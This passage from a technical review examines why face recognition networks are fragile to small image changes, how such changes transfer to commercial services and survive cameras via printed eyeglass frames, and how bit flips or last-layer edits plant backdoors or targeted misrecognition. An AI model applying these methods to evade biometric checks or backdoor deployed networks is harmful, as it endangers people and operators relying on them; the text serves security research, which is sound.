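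A classifier that measures the distance from the centre and compares it with 1.15 is perfect, and no change shorter than 0.15 alters its answer. But *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reports that Gilmer and colleagues found it extremely difficult to train standard networks to be robust on this task when the number of dimensions is large. Classifying a point by its nearest known neighbour also fails. In many dimensions, two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.3 × √2 = 1.84 apart, whereas a point on the outer sphere is only about √(1 + 1.69) = 1.64 from a random point on the inner one.

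In high-dimensional geometry, errors can lie close to typical points even when a network is almost perfectly accurate. Suppose a network errs on one in a million points of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions. These errors are farthest from a typical point when they form a single round cap. Even then, half of all points lie within about 4.75 / √500 = 0.21 of an error, although two random points are about 1.41 apart.

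*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), by Shafahi and colleagues, generalises this argument. If a class takes up enough space, nearly every point of the other classes lies close to it, whatever the shape of the boundary. For example, if a classifier gives one answer on half of a sphere of radius 1 in 37,632 dimensions, at least 97% of the whole sphere lies within 0.01 of that half.

The result depends on the data being spread out. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that when each class is confined to a small region of a sphere in 100 dimensions, a flat boundary between the regions is quite robust. Real photographs also fill very little of the space of possible images, since almost any random setting of the pixels looks like static.

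*The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) tested the assumption on real images and concluded that it fails because each class is too concentrated. The paper still found that larger images are easier to attack. For one collection, the average squared change needed for an error fell about 15-fold as the image size rose from 64 to 400, so the RMS change fell to about a quarter. This differs from Tanay and Griffin's result with enlarged digits, perhaps because they used linear classifiers and enlarged the pictures by interpolation, which adds pixels but little new detail. The 2026 paper does not establish whether the geometry, the images or the networks cause the effect.

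### What errors in random noise imply

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) makes a more limited geometric argument. It starts from the errors that networks are observed to make on noisy images and calculates how close the nearest error should be.

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat, so that all errors lie on its far side. Mathematicians call such a region a half-space. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per value moves the image in every direction, but only the movement towards the boundary matters. That movement also has standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. If a share μ of noisy copies cross the boundary, its distance is

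d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.1 of the brightness range and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy is much farther from the original, at a distance of σ√n. For a face crop with 37,632 values, that is 0.1 × 194 = 19.4, or 83 times as far. In brightness steps, noise of 25.5 steps per value that fools the network once in a hundred tries implies an error at an RMS change of only 0.31 steps.

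Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they measured how much noise produced a 1% error rate, then used the gradient to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line, so these networks' adversarial examples were about as close to the original images as the formula predicted from their errors in noise.

The match is looser for individual images. For a picture of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies as "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, but the search found one at 0.189. It also found an error of another kind at 0.024. On the same assumption, about 38% of the noisy copies would have to be wrong for an error to be that close.

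Face data allow a very rough check. Kang and colleagues' ArcFace model had a 6.8% error rate under Gaussian noise whose strength averaged about 58 brightness steps. From these figures, the formula gives an RMS change of about 0.45 steps. Yang and colleagues' best method needed median changes of 0.39 to 0.85 steps on their fifteen networks. The formula gives the right order of magnitude, though the agreement could be partly luck, since the studies used different models and an error rate averaged over easy and hard pairs is not the rate for a typical pair.

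The formula does not explain why networks make errors on noisy inputs. It also fails for one digit-recognition network that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples. That network resisted small, deliberately chosen changes better than an ordinary one but was no more robust to noise, because its decision boundary was far from flat.

### The comparison with human vision

A person looking at a face crop on a screen also receives 37,632 values, but does not mistake the face for someone else's after a change of one brightness step. The number of dimensions alone therefore cannot make a viewer fragile, and how the viewer processes the image must also matter.

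But people and networks have not faced the same test. Researchers use a network's gradient to search for its errors, and nobody can compute the gradient of a person's vision. Researchers usually show people images made to fool a network, which tests only whether the network's errors carry over to them. By that standard, many networks also look robust. In Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiment, changes just large enough to always fool a network trained on half of the images made a network trained on the other half err only 5.9% of the time. Tanay and Griffin suggest challenging people who worry about adversarial examples for humans to generate some.

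Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for any fixed decision rule, even a person's. If the rule errs on a share μ of images with noise of standard deviation σ, and μ is below one half, then half of these noisy images lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Suppose a person misjudges 1% of the noisy copies of a face picture, where the noise is 50 brightness steps. Half of the noisy copies are then within an RMS change of 0.6 steps of a picture that this person would misjudge. People's answers vary from one viewing to the next, so they do not follow a fixed rule exactly. The theorem also covers only the noisy copies, so for people, clean photographs could be much farther from an error.

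Comparing how well people and networks tolerate noise is fairer. Ford and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks were clearly worse than people at recognising images in Gaussian noise. If errors in noise are linked to errors caused by small adversarial changes, it should take a larger change to make a person misidentify an image than to make a network do so, though people could still be fooled.

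*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* argues that the set of images a network takes to show a given thing has far too many dimensions. A simplified case shows how extra dimensions would bring this set closer to all other images. If the accepted images formed a flat k-dimensional sheet in the n-dimensional space of all images, a random point at distance 1 from the sheet's centre would typically be √(1 − k/n) from the sheet. With k = 100 and n = 37,632, the distance is almost 1. With k = 37,120, the number of directions in which a face crop can change while its embedding stays nearly fixed, the distance is only 0.12.

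### Too few parameters or too little data

A network may also be fragile because it is too small to fit its training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a result of this kind. Smoothness here means a small Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the output changes anywhere. If a network with p parameters fits n noisy training examples of d values each more closely than the noise allows, this constant is at least of the order of

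√(nd / p)

A network needs about n parameters to fit n training examples, but about nd to fit them smoothly, where d is the number of values in each input. For a million face crops, nd is about 38 billion. The networks in Yang and colleagues' table have between 1.2 and 44 million parameters, so by this measure they are far too small to fit that many crops smoothly.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means roughly that most of the data lie close to any set that contains a fair share of them, again as on spheres in many dimensions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without this assumption the general bound falls to √(n / p), and about n parameters may be enough. The factor of 37,632 therefore depends on whether face images satisfy isoperimetry, which real images appear to violate. The choice of loss seems less important, because later work extended such laws from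 squared error to common classification losses, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026).

If networks were as smooth as Bubeck and Sellke's formula allows, larger ones should be clearly more robust. Yang and colleagues' ArcFace model has about 36 times as many parameters as MobileFace, so it could be six times as smooth for the same training set. Yet the change needed to fool it was only 6% larger for dodging and 28% larger for impersonation. This is consistent with the theorem, because training may not make a network as smooth as the theorem allows. But it suggests that size is not what currently limits the robustness of these face networks.

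The amount of data may matter too. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. It classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The network had enough capacity to fit noisy images, but it generalized poorly to new ones. More varied training images might narrow this gap, though the experiment did not test that.

### Features that share directions

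Two papers from 2025 investigate whether the fragility comes from how networks store what they have learned. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than 512 features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works as long as few features are active at once, because the overlaps then cause only a little interference, which the network can learn to suppress with a threshold.

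According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), a chosen perturbation breaks this condition by slightly activating many features that overlap with the same target. With aᵢ for the activation of feature i and vᵢ for its direction, the interference with the target's direction v is

Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · v)

In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.044. Five fully active features then produce an interference of about √5 × 0.044 = 0.1, which a threshold of 0.3 would suppress. If an attacker instead activates 1,000 features by only 0.02 each, choosing every sign so that the contributions add up, the interference is about 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.035 = 0.7, where 0.035 is the average overlap when signs are ignored. This is too large for the threshold to suppress. The linear explanation uses the same arithmetic, but with pixels instead of features inside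 the network.

If overlap between features causes the fragility, networks that pack more features into the same number of dimensions should be more fragile, and the overlaps should predict which input changes cause errors. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes this trade-off between capacity and interference and cites a 2022 demonstration in toy models, where researchers can see all the features. The prediction is harder to test in a large network because researchers first have to identify the features. The paper also notes that researchers do not yet know whether networks suppress interference or use it.

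Face networks are crowded at the output. ArcFace's training, for example, has to place the centres of some 85,000 people in 512 dimensions, so at most 512 of them can be perpendicular to one another. But crowding among people at the output does not show how earlier layers store features such as eyes, noses or skin texture.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Most of these explanations can be true together. The example with 10,000 faintly different pixels combines two of them, because its fragile pattern is predictive and a linear classifier can use it by averaging the pixels. Too little data could explain why a network never learns to ignore such patterns, and superposition could add further weaknesses inside the network. The flat boundary in Ford and colleagues' formula is also a form of linearity.

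Other claims do conflict. Errors that fill broad regions along the gradient contradict the idea that errors generally lie in tiny, scattered pockets. Training a new network on altered and relabelled images teaches it something useful about ordinary ones, which should not happen if overfitting is the only cause. And if *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is right that most convolutional networks are fragile, fragility may arise without fragile patterns in the data.

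The evidence on linearity, noise and network size in face recognition comes from benchmarks designed for other purposes. The experiments on predictive patterns and superposition described above did not use face matching. Repeating the relabelling experiment on faces would help most. Researchers would alter each photograph until a network matched it to somebody else, label it as that person, train a new network on the relabelled photographs and test it on pairs of unaltered photographs of people it had never seen.

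The labels would need more care than in the original experiment. If every picture of Anna were relabeled as Ben, the new network could learn Anna's ordinary face under Ben's name and still match ordinary photographs well, because verification does not depend on names. No two photographs of the same person should therefore get the same new label. Visible resemblance would then mislead the network, so accuracy clearly above chance would mean that faces contain fragile patterns that identify people. If the new network learned nothing, accidental overlaps inside the first network would be a more likely cause of the fragility.

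A simpler experiment would test the link with noise. For each pair of photographs, researchers could measure the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies reverse the decision, then find the smallest deliberately chosen change that reverses it. If the ratio of that change's size to the noise level stays near 2.33 across pairs, a nearly flat decision boundary is enough to explain why errors lie so close to the original photographs. If the chosen changes are much smaller than the formula predicts, face networks must have weaknesses that random noise almost never reveals.

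## Whether the changes work on unseen systems and in front of a camera

Changes of one or two brightness steps reversed matches in tests where the attacker knew the network's parameters. An attacker without this knowledge usually has to compute the change on another network, called a substitute, and then try it on the target system. An adversarial example transfers if it also works against a network other than the one it was made on. If the system takes its own picture, the change must also work after being printed and photographed, despite variations in lighting and pose.

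### Why networks share errors

The straight-line estimate shows how much two networks need to have in common. Let g be the gradient of the match score on the system under attack and g′ the gradient on the substitute. The attacker moves every brightness value by ε, using the signs of g′. If the entries of both gradients resemble Gaussian draws with correlation ρ, the score on the system under attack shifts by about

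ε Σ gᵢ · sign(g′ᵢ) ≈ ρ · ε Σ |gᵢ|

This is ρ times the shift that the system's own gradient would give, so the attacker needs a budget 1/ρ times as large. ArcFace's median budget for impersonation was 1.20 steps with known parameters, so with 10 steps, a correlation of 0.12 would be enough to reverse about half the pairs. This linear estimate is unreliable over such a distance, but it helps explain why transfer tests usually allow 8 or 10 steps.

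Two networks that learned the same task from similar photographs are likely to have learned the same faint patterns, which would make their gradients correlated. The gradients would be uncorrelated if each network relied on its own accidental patterns. For everyday images, the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports the explanation that networks share patterns.

Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, found that success also depends on whether the attack aims at an embedding or a label. Steering a photograph towards another person's embedding fooled the other network in 28% of attempts, averaged over twelve pairings of networks, compared with 11% for steering it towards a label. They suggest that networks resemble one another more in their embeddings than in their labels. The label method was also at a disadvantage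 because the people in the test were usually not in the training data, so it had to aim at whatever label the substitute gave the target's photograph.

### Transfer between research networks

Zhong and Deng tried to make each of 100 photographs match each of 100 photographs of other people. They allowed a change of 10 brightness steps at every pixel and set the threshold so that one ordinary impostor pair in 1,000 would match. Each comparison used four networks that differed in only one respect, giving twelve combinations of substitute and target. The table shows the share of impostor pairs that matched, averaged over these combinations, with the lowest and highest shares in brackets.

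| Difference between the networks | Basic iterated method | With averaged gradients and random image changes | With random dropout as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 28% (5–66) | 79% (50–92) | 88% (64–97) |
| Loss | 24% (6–61) | 86% (73–97) | 91% (82–98) |
| Architecture | 19% (4–52) | 82% (54–99) | 89% (65–100) |

The basic method transfers poorly because it fits the change too closely to the substitute network. The improved methods average the gradient over successive steps and randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image. Dropout, which Zhong and Deng added, switches off a small random share of the values inside the substitute at each step. The resulting changes brought the embeddings closer together on the other networks, though less close on the substitute. Most of the gain came from methods other researchers had already published, and dropout added another 5 to 10 percentage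 points.

Transfer also depends on which network the changes were made on. With the basic method, changes made on a network trained on the large MS-Celeb-1M collection fooled a network trained on the smaller CASIA-WebFace collection 36% of the time. In the opposite direction, they succeeded 5% of the time. Similarity between the two networks cannot fully explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

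Yang and colleagues used each of their fifteen networks as a substitute for attacking the others, with a budget of 8 steps. Changes transferred well between networks of the same architecture family and between several networks whose losses use an angular margin. FaceNet's changes transferred worst, but it differs from most of the others in both its architecture and its triplet loss, so this result alone doesn't show which of the two matters.

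Zhong and Deng's figures suggest that success on an unseen system depends on the architecture. Among their four networks with different losses, the one with the triplet loss was the best substitute, with success rates of 27% to 61% under the basic method. A network with FaceNet's type of architecture reached only 9% to 19% against other architectures.

The two studies had conflicting results for small networks. Yang and colleagues found that changes made on other networks easily fooled MobileNet and ShuffleNet. In Zhong and Deng's tests with the basic method, MobileNet was harder to fool than two of the three larger networks. The studies used different thresholds and training data, so neither result is strong evidence about small networks in general.

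*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2024) still describes transfer in face recognition as limited. It proposes training more varied substitutes, some from random parameters and some from pretrained ones, and then combining them. The high rates in the table are consistent with this view, because each pair of networks differed in only one respect, while a real system may differ from the substitute in all three.

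### Commercial services

Zhong and Deng also tested Face++, a commercial service whose training photographs, loss and architecture they did not know. They computed each change on three substitutes at once. At the threshold where Face++ wrongly matches one in 1,000 ordinary impostor pairs, it matched 84% to 88% of the altered pairs, depending on the substitutes. At the stricter threshold where it wrongly matches one in 100,000 ordinary pairs, it still matched 57% to 74% of the altered ones.

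For a larger test, the researchers altered 4,069 LFW photographs and submitted the usual 6,000 pairs to four services. They submitted each pair once and did not use the answers to improve the changes.

| Service | Accuracy on LFW | Accuracy on the altered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.47% | 69.28% |
| Microsoft | 98.12% | 70.93% |
| Baidu | 97.72% | 72.07% |
| Face++ | 96.95% | 73.90% |
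| All four combined | 99.65% | 72.33% |

The last row is good evidence that the services shared errors. On ordinary photographs, combining the services was more accurate than using any one alone, because one service could correct another's mistakes. On the altered photographs, the combination did about as well as the average single service.

An accuracy of 70% is also only 20 percentage points better than guessing. Zhong and Deng followed the usual LFW procedure, so they chose the threshold on altered pairs. A service that had set its threshold using ordinary photographs might have done worse.

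The paper does not state the budget for this set. It calls the changes nearly imperceptible but reports no test of whether viewers notice them. The results also apply to the services as they were in 2020, and their networks have probably changed since.

An outsider can also use a service's answers to refine an attack instead of relying on transfer. For the 2016 paper *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues trained a Face++ system to recognise ten people, then altered only the colours of glasses drawn onto photographs. They attempted four impersonations three times each, and every attempt succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair. A system that must name one of ten people is much easier to fool than one that applies a strict threshold, so attacks on other systems may need more queries.

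### Unknown preprocessing

An attacker may know the network but not the software that finds, crops and resizes the face beforehand. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of this preprocessing by using the same ArcFace network to make the changes and to test them. The study altered 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities with three dodging methods and tried seven face detectors. Two of the methods were limited to 8 steps and the third to 12.

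When the attacker and the system used the same detector, dodging succeeded at least 99% of the time. The table shows the results for one method, LowKey, when the detectors differed.

| Detector used to make the change | System uses MTCNN | System uses OpenCV | System uses Dlib | System uses Centerface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 94% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Dlib | 53% | 23% | 100% | 83% |
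| Centerface | 58% | 22% | 80% | 100% |

In the worst case, the success rate fell from 100% to 22%. Three of the detectors (MTCNN, YOLO and RetinaFace) crop faces in similar ways, and changes made with one of them worked at least 98% of the time with the others. But the overlap between crops explains little of the overall pattern. For changes made with Centerface, Croft and colleagues found that it accounted for only about 15% of the variation in loss of strength.

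Part of the pattern comes from the thresholds. Croft and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that 5% of impostor pairs match. Photographs that LowKey changed using MTCNN had an average similarity to the person's other photographs of 0.18 when the system used OpenCV and 0.33 when it used Dlib. Yet dodging succeeded less often with OpenCV, presumably because its threshold was lower. A 5% false match rate is also very loose, and dodging would succeed more often at a stricter threshold.

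The choice of resizing method barely changed the similarities, except that one attack failed whenever its maker used the simplest method (nearest-neighbour), even if the system used the same one.

An attacker can partly compensate for not knowing the detector by computing the change over several crops and resizings at once. This raised LowKey's success from 66% to 90% when the attacker otherwise used MTCNN and the system used OpenCV. But the crops came from the same software library as the detectors in the test, so the method may work less well against a detector the attacker has never tried.

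The perturbation can also disturb the face detector. In their main comparison, Croft and colleagues kept the crop from the unaltered photograph. When they let MTCNN detect the face again in the altered one, the new crop overlapped the old by about 94%, and LowKey lost some of its effect, with the similarity between the altered and original photographs rising from −0.58 to −0.30. Even an attacker who knows all the software therefore does somewhat worse than the main results indicate.

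It is unclear how visible these changes were. Croft and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of about 12.5 decibels, which by the usual formula means an RMS change of about 60 brightness steps. The stated budgets of 8 to 12 steps don't allow a change that large, so the ratio or the budgets must be wrong or use another scale.

### From a stored file to a camera

All of these tests altered stored files, so they apply most directly to services that accept uploaded pictures. At a border gate or a locked door, the attacker controls only what is in front of the camera.

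Sharif and colleagues altered image files of 20 people's faces, using a system whose parameters they knew. Every attempt at dodging and impersonation succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 steps per pixel. When they printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error was 22.9 steps, about 13 times the size of the change. They concluded that such a change would be unlikely to work even if someone could apply it to a face.

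The sizes alone do not prove this, because printing errors that were independent from pixel to pixel would act like random noise and change the score very little. Printers and cameras also blur fine patterns and shift colours, which is a more serious problem because it can remove the perturbation.

#### Eyeglass frames before a camera

Sharif and colleagues therefore used eyeglass frames with a printed pattern. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face crop, and their colours could change by any amount. If every value in that area changes by 100 steps, the RMS change over the whole crop is 100 × √0.065, or about 25 steps. The median pair in Yang and colleagues' white-box tests needed less than one. The pattern is not a small perturbation in pixel terms, but the researchers found it in the same way as small perturbations, by following the network's gradient.

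Three of the researchers wore the frames. They knew the parameters of both networks, one of which could name ten people and the other 143. They took 30 to 50 photographs per session in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance, with neutral expressions and slight changes of pose. The table gives the share of photographs that fooled each network. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network gave the target a probability of at least 85% for the ten-person network or 90% for the 143-person network.

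| People the network can name | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| 10 | B | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | C | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the smaller network, Wearer C needed larger frames, which covered 10% of the crop. With frames of the ordinary size, he did not dodge recognition in any photograph. He was the only one of the ten people who wore glasses in the training photographs, so the researchers suspect that the network associated glasses with him.

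These percentages describe only three people. Photographs from one session resemble one another, so succeeding on all 40 is closer to one independent success than to 40. The comparison photographs showed the wearers without the printed frames, so some of the dodging could come from wearing bold frames of any colour. The researchers noticed that randomly coloured glasses immediately fooled Face++ on several images. This problem matters less for impersonation, since random frames would rarely make someone match one particular person out of 143.

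#### Simulated glasses, stickers and masks

Tong, Chen and colleagues (*FACESEC*, 2021) tested more networks but no real objects. They drew glasses, stickers and face masks onto stored photographs and varied what the attacker knew. One part used five networks that each identified a face as one of 100 people, with one test photograph per person. The table gives the range of dodging success across these five networks. For comparison, it also includes an attack that changes the whole image by up to 8 steps.

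| What the attacker knows | Whole image, 8 steps | Glasses | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither training photographs nor architecture | 40–87% | 3–23% | 0–5% | 26–30% |
| Training photographs | 51–92% | 3–28% | 1–6% | 32–42% |
| Architecture | 81–100% | 26–90% | 8–92% | 54–83% |
| Both | 94–100% | 98–100% | 94–100% | 99–100% |

Tong and colleagues point out that a real object is more constrained than a simulated one, so it should work no better. An attacker who knows neither the training photographs nor the architecture would therefore seldom succeed against these networks with glasses or stickers.

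They conclude that knowing the architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing the training photographs, but their experimental design may exaggerate the difference. They built each network from a public pretrained model of the same architecture, so an attacker who knew the architecture probably also started from the same parameters. Even the attacker who knew the least had other photographs of the same 100 people.

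The low rates for glasses do not hold for systems that compare embeddings. Against two such matchers, at a false match rate of one in 1,000, an attacker with no knowledge of the system dodged recognition with simulated glasses for 79% and 54% of faces. This result is more relevant to face matching, but it covers only 100 people and does not measure impersonation or how often ordinary glasses or masks would have caused the same failure.

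### Printed photographs and swapped faces

People can fool face recognition without adversarial examples. In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a substitute for a live face, such as a printed photograph or a mask of the victim. A face on a T-shirt can have a similar effect if the software detects it and treats it as the wearer's. Face-swapping software replaces the face in a video with somebody else's.

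In these cases the matcher may be working correctly. A printed photograph of Anna should have an embedding close to Anna's, and a more accurate matcher would recognise it more reliably. The system fails by accepting a picture as a live person. With an adversarial example, the matcher itself makes the error, while people still see the original person.

The two problems therefore need different tests. If a printed photograph unlocks a phone, the phone's check for a live face has a weakness, but this doesn't show that small changes can reverse its matches. A phone that rejects every photograph could still be vulnerable to such changes. Sharif and colleagues note that checks for a live face can largely stop printed photographs and masks. These checks have less evidence of an attack when a living person wears patterned glasses, because the face behind them is real.

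Eyeglass frames in a sense belong to both groups, because the wearer presents them to a camera, but they work by exploiting the network's sensitivity rather than by showing it the victim's face.

### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

There is good evidence that laboratory success overstates the danger in the field when the system uses its own camera. Sharif and colleagues knew the model's parameters, kept the light steady and chose the distance. They acknowledge that someone passing a street camera may not control the light or the distance. A face detector the attacker does not know can also undo much of a change.

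A low success rate matters less if an impostor can try repeatedly. If 16% of photographs succeed and the attempts are independent, the impostor has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. Sharif and colleagues therefore suggest that such a rate may be enough to get through a door that allows unlimited attempts. But the attempts would probably not be independent, and the two impersonations that succeeded 16% of the time never succeeded once the system applied a threshold.

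The objection is much weaker for uploaded files. Zhong and Deng fooled four commercial services with single submissions, without knowing what networks the services used. Their results are six years old, but more recent work, such as that by Croft and colleagues, shows that attackers can also allow for some unknown preprocessing. Finding out whether current services would do better requires a new test.

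None of this evidence comes from an actual crime. Tong and colleagues describe a hypothetical thief who gets past a bank's face check, and Sharif and colleagues describe a hypothetical person who makes distant surveillance systems report her in several places at once. Reports of criminals using photographs, masks or swapped faces would not be evidence of this kind of attack, because those methods do not depend on sensitivity to small changes.

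An investigator would need the image the system received, and preferably the unaltered original, to establish that a real incident involved an adversarial example. People should see the same person in both images, while the system matches only the altered one to somebody else. An investigator with only a log of match scores could not distinguish this from an ordinary false match, so such an incident might go unnoticed. A printed photograph or a swapped face is easier to recognise afterwards because the saved image shows the victim's face.

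## Small changes to the network's parameters

The experiments described so far altered photographs, or what was in front of the camera, but not the network. Someone can also make the network fail on ordinary photographs by altering its parameters. This requires access to either the file that holds the parameters or the memory of the computer that runs the network.

### What counts as a small change

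A change to the parameters can be small because it affects few of them, because it alters them by a small total amount, or because it stays within one layer. A change that is small by one of these measures can be large by another.

Counting the changed numbers is the usual measure for memory faults. Many networks store each parameter in 32 bits, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The stored value is

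(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

A single flipped bit is the smallest change a computer can store, but it can greatly change a number's value. Flipping one bit of the number 0.5 can turn it into 0.75, 1, −0.5 or about 1.7 × 10³⁸, depending on which bit is flipped.

As with images, the Euclidean norm measures the total change, and the straight-line estimate applies. Yang and colleagues' ArcFace network has 43.8 million parameters. If the gradient of a match score has Gaussian entries, changing every parameter by a tiny amount, with signs chosen to move the score, moves it √(2 × 43,800,000 / π), or about 5,300, times as far as random signs would. The factor for the pixels of a face crop was 155. This is only a calculation. A change chosen for one pair of photographs would also move the scores of others.

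A change within one layer may alter every parameter in that layer by any amount. Developers often make such changes by fine-tuning, which means retraining only the last layers of a public network on their own photographs.

### Random faults and chosen faults

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv flipped the signs of parameters in 48 networks that classify photographs of objects (*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, 2025). For many of these networks, even 100,000 random flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. When the researchers chose which parameters to flip, two flips removed 99.8% of the accuracy of the network ResNet-50, and ten flips removed more than 60% of the accuracy in 43 of the 48.

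The effect of a flip depended heavily on its layer. In the network ShuffleNetV2, one chosen flip in the first ten layers removed 93.9% of the accuracy, while five in the last ten removed 0.17%. Early layers detect simple features such as edges, and all later layers depend on them.

Random faults can be harmful. Galil and colleagues also flipped the highest exponent bit of a random parameter in a large language model, which reduced its accuracy on mathematics problems to 6%.

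Many deployed networks store most of their parameters as 8-bit whole numbers. This is called quantization, and it limits how much flipping one bit can change a parameter. But quantized networks keep a few small groups of parameters at higher precision, and Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* that most of the danger comes from flips in these groups. When they spread 64 random flips over all the stored bits, median accuracy hardly changed in five of six convolutional networks. When they drew the flips only from the high-precision groups, accuracy fell to the level of always guessing the most common answer in at least 81.5% of runs on each of ten models. The median successful run needed at most 24 flips.

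Even a randomly placed fault can do damage if it hits a high-precision group. In ResNet18, one random bit flip in such a group lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with 0 for a flip in an 8-bit parameter. Faults spread over the whole memory usually do little damage because the 8-bit parameters take up 90.3% to 99.8% of the stored bits.

Both studies tested general classifiers and language models rather than face matchers. Some face networks have the same architecture as the classifiers, so their accuracy would probably collapse in a similar way. An operator would soon notice a matcher that fails for nearly everyone, but a parameter change that affects only a few decisions is harder to find.

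### One flipped bit and a hidden pattern

A network has a backdoor if it works normally on most inputs but fails on inputs that someone chose in advance. These inputs often carry a particular visual pattern, called a trigger. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) installed backdoors by flipping one bit in networks that classify objects and traffic signs. On average, 99.6% of images with the trigger received the intended wrong label, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.06%.

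Large networks contain some weights that hardly matter for ordinary images. In the experiment, the flip enlarged one of these weights, and the trigger strongly activated the feature that the weight multiplies. The product of the two was then large enough to decide the label. Without the trigger, the feature stayed weak and the enlarged weight made little difference.

This result does not carry over directly to face matching. Li, Meng and colleagues changed the final classification layer, which connects features to labels. A face matcher does not use such a layer, because it compares embeddings. The method also requires an altered image, so it does not make the network fail on ordinary photographs.

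Flipping the right bit in a real computer is also difficult. The usual technique, Rowhammer, reads rows of a memory chip so fast that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Li, Meng and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the parameters and can run a program on the same machine. They acknowledge that error-correcting memory makes the attack harder, though most consumer computers lack it.

*ROBBIN* (2026) raises the further objection that only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable to Rowhammer, so the cell holding the desired bit may not flip at all. Rowhammer also flips other bits on the same device, which earlier methods did not fully take into account. One unwanted flip in an exponent or sign bit can ruin the network and expose the attack. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* extends the one-bit claim to quantized networks. These papers give good evidence that flipping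 one bit can install a backdoor in a classifier, but weaker evidence that an attacker could reliably flip only that bit.

### Editing only the last layer

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, made a face matcher fail on chosen people in ordinary photographs, without a trigger. They edited only the last layer of a public version of FaceNet that produces 512-number embeddings. One kind of edit made the matcher reject pairs of photographs of the same chosen person, and the other made it accept photographs of two chosen people as the same person.

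The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times. Each time, they used nine tenths of the chosen person's photographs to work out the edit and tested it on the rest. In tests on ten celebrities, each targeted by a separate edit, the system rejected between 97.02% and 98.31% of genuine pairs. After an edit that merged the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, it accepted 98.47% of pairs with one photograph of each actor.

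The celebrity pairs gave better results than randomly chosen people did. The table shows the averages for random people, in percent, with networks trained on two collections. SLLFW is a harder version of LFW in which the impostor pairs show people who look alike.

| Training photographs | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after a rejection edit | Genuine pairs rejected | Accuracy after a merging edit | Merged pairs accepted |
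|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35 | 99.32 | 97.41 | 99.30 | 94.82 |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30 | 98.33 | 97.67 | 98.33 | 89.73 |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 94.85 | 94.69 | 99.48 | 94.66 | 77.48 |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 92.75 | 92.68 | 99.53 | 92.74 | 67.52 |

The accuracy columns report accuracy on other people. Zehavi and colleagues state that this accuracy fell by less than 0.05% in most cases. That holds for a narrow majority, 12 of the 22 averages they report for single edits, and the largest drop was 0.19 percentage points. On a test of 6,000 pairs, 0.05 percentage points is three pairs.

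Merging worked less well on SLLFW because the researchers set the threshold that gave the best accuracy on each test, and SLLFW's look-alike impostors require a stricter one. A stricter threshold rejects more of the merged pairs, but also more of the genuine pairs that the other edit pushes apart. At a threshold that allows one false match in a million, merging would therefore probably succeed less often than these figures suggest, and the other edit more often. LFW has too few impostor pairs to show whether the edits also cause more false matches among strangers at that threshold.

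### Why the average hides the edit

The rejection edit removes one direction from the embedding space. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points towards the average embedding of the chosen person, and v the embedding of some photograph, also of length 1. The edit takes away the part of v that lies along u. If φ is the angle between them, then

share of squared length removed = (v · u)² = cos²φ

In 512 dimensions, the squared length of a random embedding is, on average, spread equally across 512 perpendicular directions. Removing one direction therefore eliminates about 0.2% (1/512) of the squared length on average. If v shows the chosen person, φ is small and the edit removes most of the squared length.

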